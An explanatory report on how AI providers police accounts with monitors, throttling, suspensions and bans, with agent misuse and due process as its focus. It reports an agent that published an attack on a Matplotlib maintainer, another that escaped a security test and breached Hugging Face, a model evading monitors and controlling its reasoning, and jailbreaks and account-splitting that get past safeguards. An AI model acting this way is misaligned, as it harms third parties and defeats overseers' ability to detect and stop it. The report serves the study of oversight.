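# Account bans, rate limits and plan restrictions by AI model providers: how well they curb risky agent use and how fairly they treat users

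## What a provider can do to an account, and why agents make it matter

The providers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep those models on their own servers and sell or give access to people who open an account. When a provider no longer trusts an account, it can warn the holder, slow the account down, remove features, suspend the account or close it permanently. Together, these measures are called account enforcement. Providers use them against hackers, fraudsters and people in countries they do not serve, and sometimes, by mistake, against people who have broken no rule.

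When a model only answers questions, a person decides whether to act on the answer. An agent is software in which a model itself takes actions in many steps, such as running code or sending messages, with little human input. It can affect people who have never dealt with the provider, even while its owner is asleep. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic attributed its new rules on attacking computers and networks to the growth of these abilities, and named scaled abuse, malware and cyber attacks among the risks.

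### From the provider to the third party

Someone who wants a place in a full gym class might set an agent to get one. Their account with a model provider comes with a secret key that lets programs send requests in the account's name through the provider's API (application programming interface). They put the key into a harness, the program that gives the model tools and memory and calls it in a loop. The harness sends the provider the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model's reply names a next step, such as opening the gym's booking page. The harness carries out that step on the person's own computer, adds the result to the record and sends the next request. One errand can take dozens of these rounds. Throughout, the provider only receives and returns text and never connects to the gym's website. The gym can see the visits to its site, but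 the other people on the waiting list can't see any of this activity.

This is close to a real case. Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, described an agent that broke into the system and removed someone from a waiting list. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that anyone can download.

Often another firm builds an application on the provider's model, and that firm's customers may not know whose model they are using. Lawyers have trouble saying who is responsible in such a chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal analysis, gives three reasons: firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a firm may not know that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when several firms' components are used together. It calls the result "accountability fragmentation". *Mapping the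 AI Supply Chain* (2026) takes a related term, "accountability horizon", from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues. The term means that a firm sees little of the chain beyond the companies it has contracts with.

The gym can block the agent, but that protects only one gym. The developers of an open-source harness cannot turn the agent off, because their code runs on a stranger's machine. The operator, meaning the person who started the agent, can turn it off, provided that somebody can find them. In February 2026 a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, rejected code that an agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer, who described it in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* as "of unknown ownership". The maintainer had to wait for the operator to come forward, as the title of the follow-up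 post indicates ("The Operator Came Forward", copied in AI Incident Database's *Report 6894*, 2026).

A provider can halt an agent by declining its next request, because the harness then has no next step to carry out. This works no matter who owns the agent or where it runs, so the provider is often the only outsider that can stop it. But an operator can get around this by putting another provider's key into the same harness, or by switching to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without an account.

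The provider must also know which account to stop, which is hard because of what *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls an "observability gap". The provider sees requests and the accounts that sent them but not what the agent does outside, while the people affected see what the agent does but not its account, so neither can connect the two alone. The paper proposes that an accountable body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, place distinctive text where the agent will read it. The agent then passes the text to the model in its next request, where the provider can look for it and identify the account. This works only if the provider cooperates and the agent is still running and reading.

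Making a model safe beforehand only partly removes the need to act against accounts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the European Union's AI Act, argues that some risks are best handled in the model itself, because every downstream developer would otherwise have to build the same safeguard against, for example, prohibited content. But it also argues that a provider cannot fully foresee risks that appear only once the model is combined with particular tools in a particular setting. Some misuse will therefore come to light only in operation, when it is too late to train the model differently but the provider can still restrict the account.

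*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. A provider fits this scheme awkwardly because it can do a lot to prevent harm but knows relatively little about what is happening. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". An account holder can therefore lose access over an agent's action that they neither ordered nor saw.

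### The measures, from mildest to harshest

The mildest measure ends a single conversation. The account stays as it was, and the user can open a new chat at once.

A provider issues a warning to tell a user that it believes a request broke its rules. The warning doesn't restrict anything and works only if a person reads it and cares, so it is a weak tool against an agent running unattended. It can also go to someone other than the person who broke the rules. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on the amount of violating behaviour across the customer's entire API account, so a firm whose application serves thousands of people may receive one because of a handful of them.

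The next measure is refusing a request. Either the model declines or a filter blocks the answer. Refusals affect many people with honest purposes, especially in fields such as computer security, where attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Anthropic acknowledges in its usage policy that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". It also offers programmes in which security and life-science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards.

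A provider can slow, or throttle, an account by capping how many requests it may send in a given time. This affects agents far more than chat, because an agent that needs dozens of requests for one errand will reach the cap quickly, while a person typing questions may never notice it.

A provider can also remove a feature or a model without restricting the rest of the account. It might withhold its most capable model, or forbid users from running an outside harness on a cheap subscription, as in the dispute over OpenClaw and Anthropic's subscription plans.

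Suspension cuts off all access, for a time or until someone reviews the case. Anthropic suspends whole organisations as well as individuals. When it notices unusual activity, it can put an organisation on hold, and even members whose own accounts are in good standing lose access through that organisation until a review clears it.

A ban is meant to be permanent. People banned by Anthropic can still log in to appeal, delete the account and export their data, although the company may restrict the export depending on the violation. Anthropic forbids them to come back under another account and forbids other users to lend them one.

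The harshest measure a provider can take is to report a user to the authorities. Anthropic's usage policy commits the company to doing this when it detects child sexual abuse material or a minor at imminent risk of abuse. In its Transparency Hub, a public page of enforcement figures, Anthropic (2026) counted 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house that passes such reports on to the police. Most of them, 12,614, came from matching the fingerprints of files against those of known material. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that judges uncatalogued material. Mistakes are easier to make with the classifier than with fingerprint matching, and a mistaken report is much more serious for the person reported than losing a subscription.

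The policy doesn't require Anthropic to apply these measures in order of severity. It may take any of them, including termination, "if we suspect that you may have violated" the rules. Suspicion is a low threshold. Under the Transparency Hub's more demanding wording, the company may act if it learns "that a user has violated" them.

Anthropic enforces one recent rule mainly through the mildest sanction, ending the conversation. Since 12 November 2026, its usage policy has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", a change announced on 8 October in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The rule is narrower than the ban on users who bully the chatbot that some newspapers reported. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company means it only for extreme cases of repeated cruelty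 "with no discernible purpose", and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research on models. As SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) points out, the announcement does not mention closing accounts. It describes Claude's ability to end a conversation as the "primary enforcement mechanism". Anthropic introduced that ability in August 2025 in case its models have interests that deserve protection, though it says it is highly uncertain whether they do.

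The policy itself doesn't include this restraint. The new clause is listed with harassment and the promotion of self-harm, and the general power to suspend or terminate accounts covers the whole list. Anthropic could therefore still ban a user for cruelty to Claude, and it could revise the mild response it has announced.

Ending the chat is still a sensible choice. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, noted that nobody outside Anthropic knows how it will tell frustration from gratuitous cruelty. With a line that unclear, Anthropic will end some chats wrongly, but the user loses a minute and can simply start another, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) confirms. Ending the chat also stops the conduct that the rule forbids, at least for the moment. It would do almost nothing against somebody writing malware,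 who could continue in the next chat. The measure also covers only Claude.ai and Claude Code, Anthropic's own chat and coding products, so it doesn't apply to an agent in somebody else's harness.

### Four purposes, one set of tools

Preventing harm is the purpose that providers stress and the one that matters most for risky agents, but their rules serve other purposes too. Anthropic's usage policy has a section called "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", which forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts. The same section also forbids access from countries outside the company's list of supported regions, payment with stolen cards, training another AI model on Claude's answers without permission, and the resale of access, including services that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription.

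A provider can legitimately ban accounts to keep out users in unsupported regions, stop fraud, or protect revenue and scarce computing capacity. These bans differ from bans meant to prevent harm, both in what they accomplish and in what counts as a mistake. For example, a student who signs up from an unsupported country to get help with chemistry homework has broken a rule but endangered nobody. Banning the student isn't a false positive, because the provider correctly identified a violation, but it doesn't reduce risk. The purposes also overlap in practice. Someone who uses a model to write malware may well pay with a stolen card and hide their location, and the provider may close the account for whichever violation is easiest to prove.

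Anthropic's total of 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 combines breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the regional rules. It is nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The increase might reflect more dangerous use, better detection or a campaign against bulk sign-ups from unsupported countries. Because the totals do not separate these causes, they cannot be used to measure how much harm the bans prevented.

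### Due process, and the right to choose one's customers

Due process means fair procedure before or after a penalty. For a closed account it has five parts. The provider notifies the user that it has closed the account or is about to. It gives reasons specific enough to show which rule and which conduct are at issue. The user can respond. Someone independent of the original decision reviews it. If the decision was wrong, the provider at least restores the account, and might also compensate the user for losses in the meantime.

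The idea of due process comes from the law on governments. The US Constitution forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without it, but doesn't bind a private company that closes an account. People apply the idea to companies anyway because a provider, like a government, writes the rules, looks for violations, decides who is guilty and imposes the penalty. The user often cannot see the evidence. A freelance programmer whose tools all run on one provider's model, or a small firm that has built its product on it, can lose a livelihood because of an automated score. ConductAtlas' *Account Termination Without Notice*, an entry in a commercial tracker of terms of service, criticizes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy for not guaranteeing notice or an appeal and for giving users no period in which to fix the problem. Anthropic does offer an appeal form, but a company can withdraw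 a voluntary form more easily than a right to appeal.

The objection is that a company may choose its customers, just as a shopkeeper can turn somebody away without a hearing. Access rests on an agreement. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that they are a contract, and the usage policy is part of it. A provider also has less power over people than the state, which can imprison them. It can only stop serving them, and they can take their money elsewhere. The practical objections are that advance notice gives an attacker time to finish, precise reasons show the attacker what to avoid next time, and carefully reviewing every closed account would be expensive when many are throwaways.

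Much of the disagreement depends on how easily the user can replace the account. The comparison with a shop works well when there are many providers and the customer loses little by switching, but badly for a business with months of work tied to a single provider. The argument from speed supports acting before the user has had a say, but does little to justify refusing to listen afterwards. That distinction is long established in public law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop payments before holding a full hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, how likely the procedure was to produce a mistake, how much further safeguards would help, and the burden they would place on the government. No court has to apply that test to a provider, but the same considerations arise whenever a monitor flags an agent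 in the middle of a task.

A provider bears only part of the harm when it makes the wrong decision about an account. Letting a dangerous agent keep running harms someone like the Matplotlib maintainer, while stopping a harmless one harms the account holder. The rest of this report is therefore about how much risk account enforcement removes and who is harmed by its errors.

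## From a flagged request to a suspended user or organisation

Account enforcement usually begins with an automated monitor that scores text for signs of a violation, because providers handle too many requests for people to read. Employees then examine some of what the monitors find. A provider also knows how a customer pays, where they connect from and often what device they use, which helps it detect stolen cards and customers in unsupported countries. People outside the company report abuse, and other companies pass on tips. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July, refers to "a variety of signals" but does not list them.

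### How a monitor judges a request

OpenAI monitors the most dangerous subjects, cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, in two stages, because running a slow, careful model over all traffic would be expensive. A fast classifier first checks only whether a message concerns one of these subjects, so it flags both virologists and would-be poisoners. Flagged messages then go to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, that compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks any answer in a high-risk category.

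The larger models in the family, Sol and Terra, have a further check that runs while they generate an answer. It checks the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces text, for patterns that tend to come before harmful content. When it finds one, the system stops sending the answer to the user until a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the text resumes, and the user may notice only a short delay.

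OpenAI tested the whole system on a set of hard cases: borderline conversations from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and invented conversations covering dangers that had not appeared in practice. The system flagged 94.8 per cent of the violations in biology and 80.6 per cent of those in cybersecurity. The rates in ordinary traffic may be quite different, because OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty.

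The partial scores are less encouraging. In cybersecurity, the system flagged 74.9 per cent of violating prompts and 79.8 per cent of violating answers. If the misses were unrelated, checking both would have caught about 95 per cent of cases, but it caught only 80.6 per cent. Assuming that OpenAI scored the same cases each time, most of the cases missed at the prompt were also missed at the answer, so checking both caught few more than checking answers alone.

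OpenAI expects serious help with hacking to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so an attacker's agent has to get past the monitor many times. If every request had an independent 19.4 per cent chance of getting through, five in a row would succeed only about once in 3,600 tries. But the chances are no longer independent once the attacker has a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many different tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found such jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some kept working while an agent carried out long tasks such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, and AISI expected to find more. AISI had help that real attackers lack, including access to the safety reasoner's reasoning and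 live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged.

OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically. The best jailbreak let Sol solve 83.0 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, with blocking off and 10.0 per cent with it on. Further fixes reduced the 10.0 per cent to zero.

The next model seems to resist such attacks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra by itself refused 91.5 per cent of cyber jailbreak attempts, against 59.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI had designed the attempts to break earlier models. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. OpenAI itself found new ones that produced help with exploits, and took measures against them.

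Jailbreaks are a good reason for providers to monitor accounts as well as individual requests. Finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and a provider can count each one against the account it came from.

OpenAI states that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol "block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. This figure measures how much the company blocks, and OpenAI concedes that some of the extra blocks fall on honest users. Those users can retry the prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI published the monitor's recall but not its precision, the share of flagged cases that are violations, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the extra blocks stopped an attacker.

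### From flagged requests to a restricted account

Even a better classifier will still miss some misuse if it judges requests one at a time. As OpenAI notes in its analysis of threats from Astra, a user can combine permissible steps into something harmful, and can spread them over several sessions, products or accounts. An administrator might routinely ask how a hospital's login system works, how to scan a network for outdated software and how to keep a remote connection open. If somebody with no connection to the hospital asks all three, the questions together look like preparations for a break-in.

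The provider also keeps a record for each account. OpenAI may send an account that reaches a set level of risk to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. The company doesn't publish the levels, which differ between products and change over time.

Suppose a mildly suspicious request adds one point to an account, a plainly malicious one adds five, points expire after 30 days, and a review begins at 20. A security tester who sends one mildly suspicious request every working day will reach 20 in four weeks. Someone who asks for working malware four times can reach it in an afternoon, but if they spread those requests across four accounts, each account stays at five points and no review begins. A threshold like this therefore sends both the honest tester and the criminal who uses only one account to review, which has to tell them apart.

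In its reviews, OpenAI looks for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. Its example for cybersecurity is repeated attempts at exploit chaining (combining several flaws into one attack). The company can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access (a programme for vetted users), withdraw the most advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

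With Astra, OpenAI added a measure between blocking and banning. For accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, the model refuses most of the dual-use security work (work useful to both attackers and defenders) that it would do for other users. The monitors for these accounts are also given more context. This is milder than a suspension and makes sense where the evidence is weak. But a user who gets more refusals than a colleague has no obvious way to tell whether the cause is a poor risk rating or the model's usual caution.

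OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain", and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

### When the agent, and not the user, is the suspect

These measures address misuse by the user, but an agent can also do damage that its user never asked for. For such cases, OpenAI introduced a separate misalignment monitor with Astra. It checks the agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning that the model writes out as it works) for steps outside the user's instructions, such as deleting data or sending private files elsewhere. If it detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation. The account stays open because its holder has not been accused of wrongdoing.

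A provider can monitor an agent better than anyone else because it can read the agent's reasoning, while an outsider sees only its actions. OpenAI reported that when AISI tested monitors on GPT-5.6 Sol, those that saw only actions were much less reliable than those that read the reasoning. This advantage may be shrinking. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol had, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when OpenAI told it to in tests.

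The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. When it pauses an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and let the agent continue, but a task run through the API stops. Some API requests reach OpenAI as self-contained messages with no lasting label for the conversation. OpenAI can check these and alert the customer, but it cannot join them into one history or pause the conversation automatically. A harness that resends the whole record each time, like the one in the gym example, may well send requests of this kind. OpenAI would then have to refuse the agent's requests or restrict the account.

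Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that the new checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. Long runs are vulnerable because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor raised a false alarm on only one step in 10,000, an agent that took 2,000 steps overnight would still have an 18 per cent chance of at least one interruption, which its owner might not discover until morning.

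### One offender among 5,000 users

A business that builds an application on a provider's model sends all its customers' requests through one account. Unless the business labels each request with the customer who sent it, the provider cannot tell the customers apart.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of instructions for developers, sets out the rules for such businesses. They apply to API models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, the top levels of its risk scale. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to these models, and the application's requests then return the error code "cyber_policy". The withdrawal appears to last seven days. OpenAI mentions this period only in its advice on appeals, where it tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner. It doesn't explain what happens if a review takes longer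 than a week.

An application can give each of its users a code and attach it to every request they make, in an optional field called the safety identifier. If a user's requests cross the threshold, OpenAI can then cut off only that user, whereas it may cut off the entire organisation if the application doesn't send these codes.

Suppose 5,000 people use an application to maintain their websites, and one of them uses it to look for ways into other people's sites. If the application sends no user identifiers and OpenAI suspends its access for seven days, all 5,000 lose the service. If the application does send identifiers, OpenAI can block only the offender for the same seven days, and the other 4,999 keep their access.

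Identifiers also affect whether OpenAI has to act at all. As a made-up example, suppose a business has 5,000 users, and each week the monitor wrongly flags one request from one in every 500 honest users. One offender sends 15 flagged requests a week, and OpenAI suspends any customer that reaches 20. The honest users add ten flags, which brings the total to 25, so the business loses access. If it grew to 10,000 users, the honest ones would produce 20 flags, and it would lose access even without an offender. With identifiers, OpenAI could count each user's flags separately, and hardly any honest user would have more than one. It could then set the limit for an individual at ten or five and catch the offender sooner. OpenAI may well adjust its thresholds to a customer's size, but any system that pools flags from thousands of unrelated users will have some version of this problem.

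The rules also seem to protect individual users better than organisations, even though wrongly suspending an organisation does more damage. OpenAI mentions human review and warnings when it describes cutting off an individual user, but not when it describes suspending a whole organisation.

An identifier is only as reliable as the application's sign-up process. If anyone can register in a minute with a new email address, an offender can return with a new code and look like a new user to OpenAI. A dishonest business could also invent codes to spread its own suspicious requests over hundreds of imaginary users. OpenAI therefore has good reason to keep the power to suspend an organisation. An honest business still has little reason to leave the field empty, because the code doesn't need to contain a name and sending it is much less disruptive than a week without service.

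The person OpenAI cuts off this way has an agreement only with the application's developer, so any explanation has to come from the developer, who may know little more than the error code.

### When the provider keeps no record

Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. A law firm or a hospital might want this to keep client or patient information confidential. The arrangement makes enforcement harder because a reviewer cannot read the conversations that led to a flag.

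OpenAI makes up for this by acting on single requests. If a request looks suspicious, the customer may get an error instead of an answer, sometimes after part of the answer has arrived. The thresholds still apply, so a customer whose requests are flagged often enough can lose access for one identifier or for the whole organisation. Presumably OpenAI keeps a count of flags without keeping the flagged text.

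These customers gain confidentiality, but they face more abrupt interruptions, and OpenAI keeps no copy of the text for either side to consult in a dispute. OpenAI's promises about data also mean that it cannot always explain in detail why its misalignment monitor paused a conversation. A single refused request and a complete loss of access can both produce the "cyber_policy" code, so an agent's harness cannot tell from the code whether to skip a step or stop working. Retrying may lead to more flags.

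### Seventy accounts in one morning

In April 2026, an employee of an agricultural technology company, posting as alpinisme, described Anthropic's suspension of the whole company in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. According to the post, which gives only the company's side, about 70 colleagues woke up on a Monday to emails suspending their Claude accounts. Each email was addressed to one person and linked to a form for a personal appeal. The employee at first thought the ban was individual and tried to work out what they had done. Colleagues then compared notes on Slack and realised that Anthropic had suspended everyone, including the administrators, who had received no warning. A day and a half later, the company had still not received a reply.

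The company also had a separate API account under the same administrators. That account's key kept working, and a renewal bill arrived after the suspension. But the administrators could no longer see the company's usage or bills, because Anthropic had blocked their email addresses.

Safety identifiers would not have helped here, because each employee had their own Claude account and Anthropic could already tell the 70 apart. Either Anthropic chose to suspend all of them for what one had done, or its reason concerned the company as a whole, such as the company's payments or location. There are reasonable arguments for suspending everyone at first. A banned employee can borrow a colleague's account, an administrator can create a new one, and if the company is a front for criminals, all its staff may be involved. These arguments justify a hold while somebody checks, but they become weaker with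 each day that nobody replies.

Leaving the API key working is harder to defend. If Anthropic feared dangerous use, it still let anybody at the suspended company who had the key use the API, which is how agents usually run. If it saw no danger in the API account, it gained nothing by preventing administrators from checking the account's activity and costs. Most likely, Anthropic managed the two products separately, and a suspension in one only partly took effect in the other.

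The employee wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had set off a monitor. This is only a guess, but a reasonable one, since some fertilisers can be used to make explosives and an agricultural company can hardly avoid discussing them. Without a reason from Anthropic, the company's staff could not know which conversations to avoid.

### Finding the account behind an agent

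In all these cases the provider knows the account and has to judge its conduct. People harmed by an agent know what it did but not which account ran it, and often they don't even know which company to contact.

Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer about whom an agent published an attack in February 2026, was in this position. Willison (2026) recounts that an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and that Shambaugh closed the proposal. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The Shamblog established from the account's public activity that the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had worked for 59 hours without a break and had published its attack eight hours in. None of this revealed who ran the agent. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists both the operator and the underlying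 model as unidentified.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. They told Shambaugh that they had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They had also left it running for six days after the attack, and The Shamblog records no explanation for that. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent had written the piece without instructions, 20 per cent that the operator had directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human had posed as an agent.

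Switching providers is not suspicious in itself. Tech Policy Press' *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* presents it as a benefit to users, since no company then builds a complete record of their online activity. But it has the same effect on a risk threshold as splitting requests among several accounts, because each provider sees only part of the user's conduct and only some of the flags.

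OpenAI's two-stage monitor would probably have missed this agent in any case, because a spiteful blog post involves neither hacking nor biology. Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak either. The agent had instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none to harm anyone. A provider would most likely have found out through a complaint from the victim, who didn't know where to send one.

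Large companies can have the same difficulty. Earlier in 2026, an agent escaped from a security test that OpenAI was running and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its test. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, the two companies identified the source only once their investigations connected, because nothing in the attack traffic pointed to OpenAI.

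The paper's proposed remedy is the planted text described earlier, which it calls a canary. If the operator isn't hiding, a reference code such as "RMA-7T4Q19" in a message is enough. Whoever planted the code also notes when the agent read it, so the provider only has to search a short span of its logs. This worked almost every time in the paper's tests on real agents.

GitHub's abuse team could have tried this method on MJ Rathbun by putting a code in a reply to the agent's proposal and sending the same code to each of the main providers. Switching between models, as the operator habitually did, would have offered little protection, because any hosted model that read the reply would have left the code in its provider's logs.

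An operator who wants to stay hidden can remove the code by running a program that rewrites everything before the model sees it. For this case, the paper uses "semantic canaries", which are features the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call or the subject, layout and style of a web page. If the operator's program alters them, the agent works from wrong information and does its job badly. In the paper's tests, these canaries still worked despite attempts to disguise them.

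These features also occur by chance, so a careless search could lead to the wrong account. Suppose each feature appears independently in one session out of ten, and the search window contains a million sessions. A canary made of five features would match about ten innocent sessions, while one made of eight would match an average of 0.01. The authority therefore needs a distinctive combination of features and a short search window. The provider should treat a match as grounds for an investigation, not yet for a ban.

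The method requires logs, so it would be of little use against a customer with zero data retention. It also requires the provider to search the conversations of many people who have nothing to do with the incident. A government could use it to unmask a critic whose agent has harmed nobody. The paper proposes that only authorised bodies with a legitimate basis be allowed to make requests, and that providers limit the number of requests and keep a record for auditors. These safeguards are sensible, but they rely on the provider to refuse a bad request from a powerful authority.

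Other proposals would have agents carry identification from the start. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines an identifier as an attribute that every agent in a given setting has and no two share. An attribute that several agents can share, such as the model they run on, is only a partial identifier, because it reduces the number of candidates but does not single out one agent. The paper favours decentralised identifiers, which are globally unique codes that software generates cryptographically without a central registry.

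A unique code does not by itself identify an agent's owner. MJ Rathbun had a unique name on GitHub, but the name did not reveal the owner because nobody had connected it to a person. An operator who can create an identifier without asking anyone can also drop it and create another. Identification would help victims only if somebody checked who was behind each code and websites turned away agents that had none.

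Official work on this is at an early stage. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies on agents, notes that the American standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, with identity and authorisation among its priorities. At a workshop described in IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, participants warned of a "traceability crisis" and discussed attaching data about origin to what agents produce. HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back* takes a different view of the Shambaugh case, suggesting that where no human decided what the agent would say, accountability may belong with the design of the system. Better design might well have prevented the attack, but it would not have helped Shambaugh find someone to stop the agent once it was running.

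Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable, hold operators liable and require platforms to enforce both. He acknowledges that AI companies have limited control over open-source models on people's own computers, where there is no provider account to find. His own case ended without anyone using a provider account to stop the agent. He asked the operator to shut it down, and The Shamblog soon noted that crabby-rathbun was no longer active on GitHub.

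## How often the wrong account is banned

When violators are rare, an automated monitor can classify almost every account correctly and still flag more innocent users than violators. Even a tiny error rate, applied to millions of innocent accounts, can produce more false alarms than there are violators.

### The arithmetic of rare offences

A monitor's precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to violators. It depends on the share of all accounts that belong to violators (v), the share of those accounts that the monitor flags (c), and the share of innocent accounts that it flags (f, the false-positive rate).

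precision = (v × c) / (v × c + (1 − v) × f)

The share of flagged accounts that are guilty is the share of all accounts that are both guilty and flagged, divided by the share of all accounts that are flagged.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to violators, and its monitor flags 90 per cent of the violators' accounts and 0.5 per cent of the innocent ones. It would flag 9,000 violators' accounts and 49,950 innocent ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to violators. If the provider banned every flagged account automatically, it would ban more than five innocent users for each violator.

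Human review makes bans much more accurate. Suppose employees review all 58,950 flagged accounts and clear 95 per cent of the innocent ones and 5 per cent of the guilty ones. The provider then bans 8,550 violators and about 2,500 innocent users. Precision rises to 77 per cent, so nearly one ban in four is still a mistake, and 450 flagged violators keep their accounts. At ten minutes per account, the review would take about 9,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for five or six full-time employees.

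This improvement depends on the reviewers noticing what the monitor missed. If they see only the flagged sentence and tend to trust the score next to it, they might clear just half of the innocent users. About 25,000 innocent people would then lose their accounts, and only about a quarter of bans would be correct.

Precision also depends on how common the offence is. If a tenth of all accounts belonged to violators, the same monitor's flags would be 95 per cent correct before any review. Fake accounts may well be that common, since one operator can register thousands, but people who use agents to hack into computers are much rarer. Most of a provider's bans for hacking could therefore be wrong even if nearly all its bans were right, and the overall average would not show this.

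The false-positive rate also varies between users. It is likely to be higher for people who run agents than for people who chat, because an agent sends far more requests and each one could trigger a false alarm.

Outsiders can fill in very little of the formula for real providers. OpenAI's tests on hard cases give some idea of c for hacking and biology, but the company has not published a matching figure for f. The share of violators may be the hardest value to find. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a non-profit's review of 13 AI developers, found that the developers report child sexual abuse material but that the prevalence of other misuse "remains unknown".

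### Anthropic's bans, appeals and overturned bans

Anthropic has published the number of bans, appeals and overturned bans for every half-year since July 2024. The percentages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate (share of appeals) | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
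|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In August 2025, Anthropic still named only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for bans. In January 2026, it added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on supported regions. It did not explain whether it had begun to count bans it used to leave out or had only described the same count more fully, so the first two rows of the table may not be comparable with the last two.

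However, the wider wording cannot explain the jump in 2026, because Anthropic listed the same grounds for the last two periods. From the first to the second, bans and appeals each rose about eightfold, while overturned bans rose 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The mix of bans may also have changed. A user can probably show that they live in a supported country more easily than they can show that their questions about malware were harmless.

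The share of bans that led to an appeal barely changed, which is weak evidence about who lost their accounts. It should have fallen sharply if almost all of the extra ten million bans had hit throwaway accounts whose operators never appeal. So either many of the new bans affected people who wanted their accounts back, or the operators of throwaway accounts also file appeals, perhaps automatically.

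### Why none of these percentages is an error rate

Estimates of how often Anthropic bans the wrong account differ by a factor of almost 29, depending on what they assume about appeals. Anthropic overturned 10.6 per cent of the bans that users appealed. Applying that rate to all 11.4 million bans gives 1.2 million mistakes in six months, but this assumes that people who appeal are typical of everyone who loses an account. The overturned bans made up only 0.37 per cent of all bans, and treating that figure as the error rate assumes that every wrongly banned user appealed and won.

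The critic's figure of 1.2 million wrongful bans is too high because it includes fake accounts created in bulk. Suppose that 10 million of the banned accounts were fakes, all correctly banned, and that none of them appealed. All the appeals would then have come from the other 1.4 million accounts. Even if 10.6 per cent of those bans were wrong, the total would be about 148,000. Innocent users are also more likely to appeal than guilty ones, so the overturn rate probably overstates the error rate among real users too.

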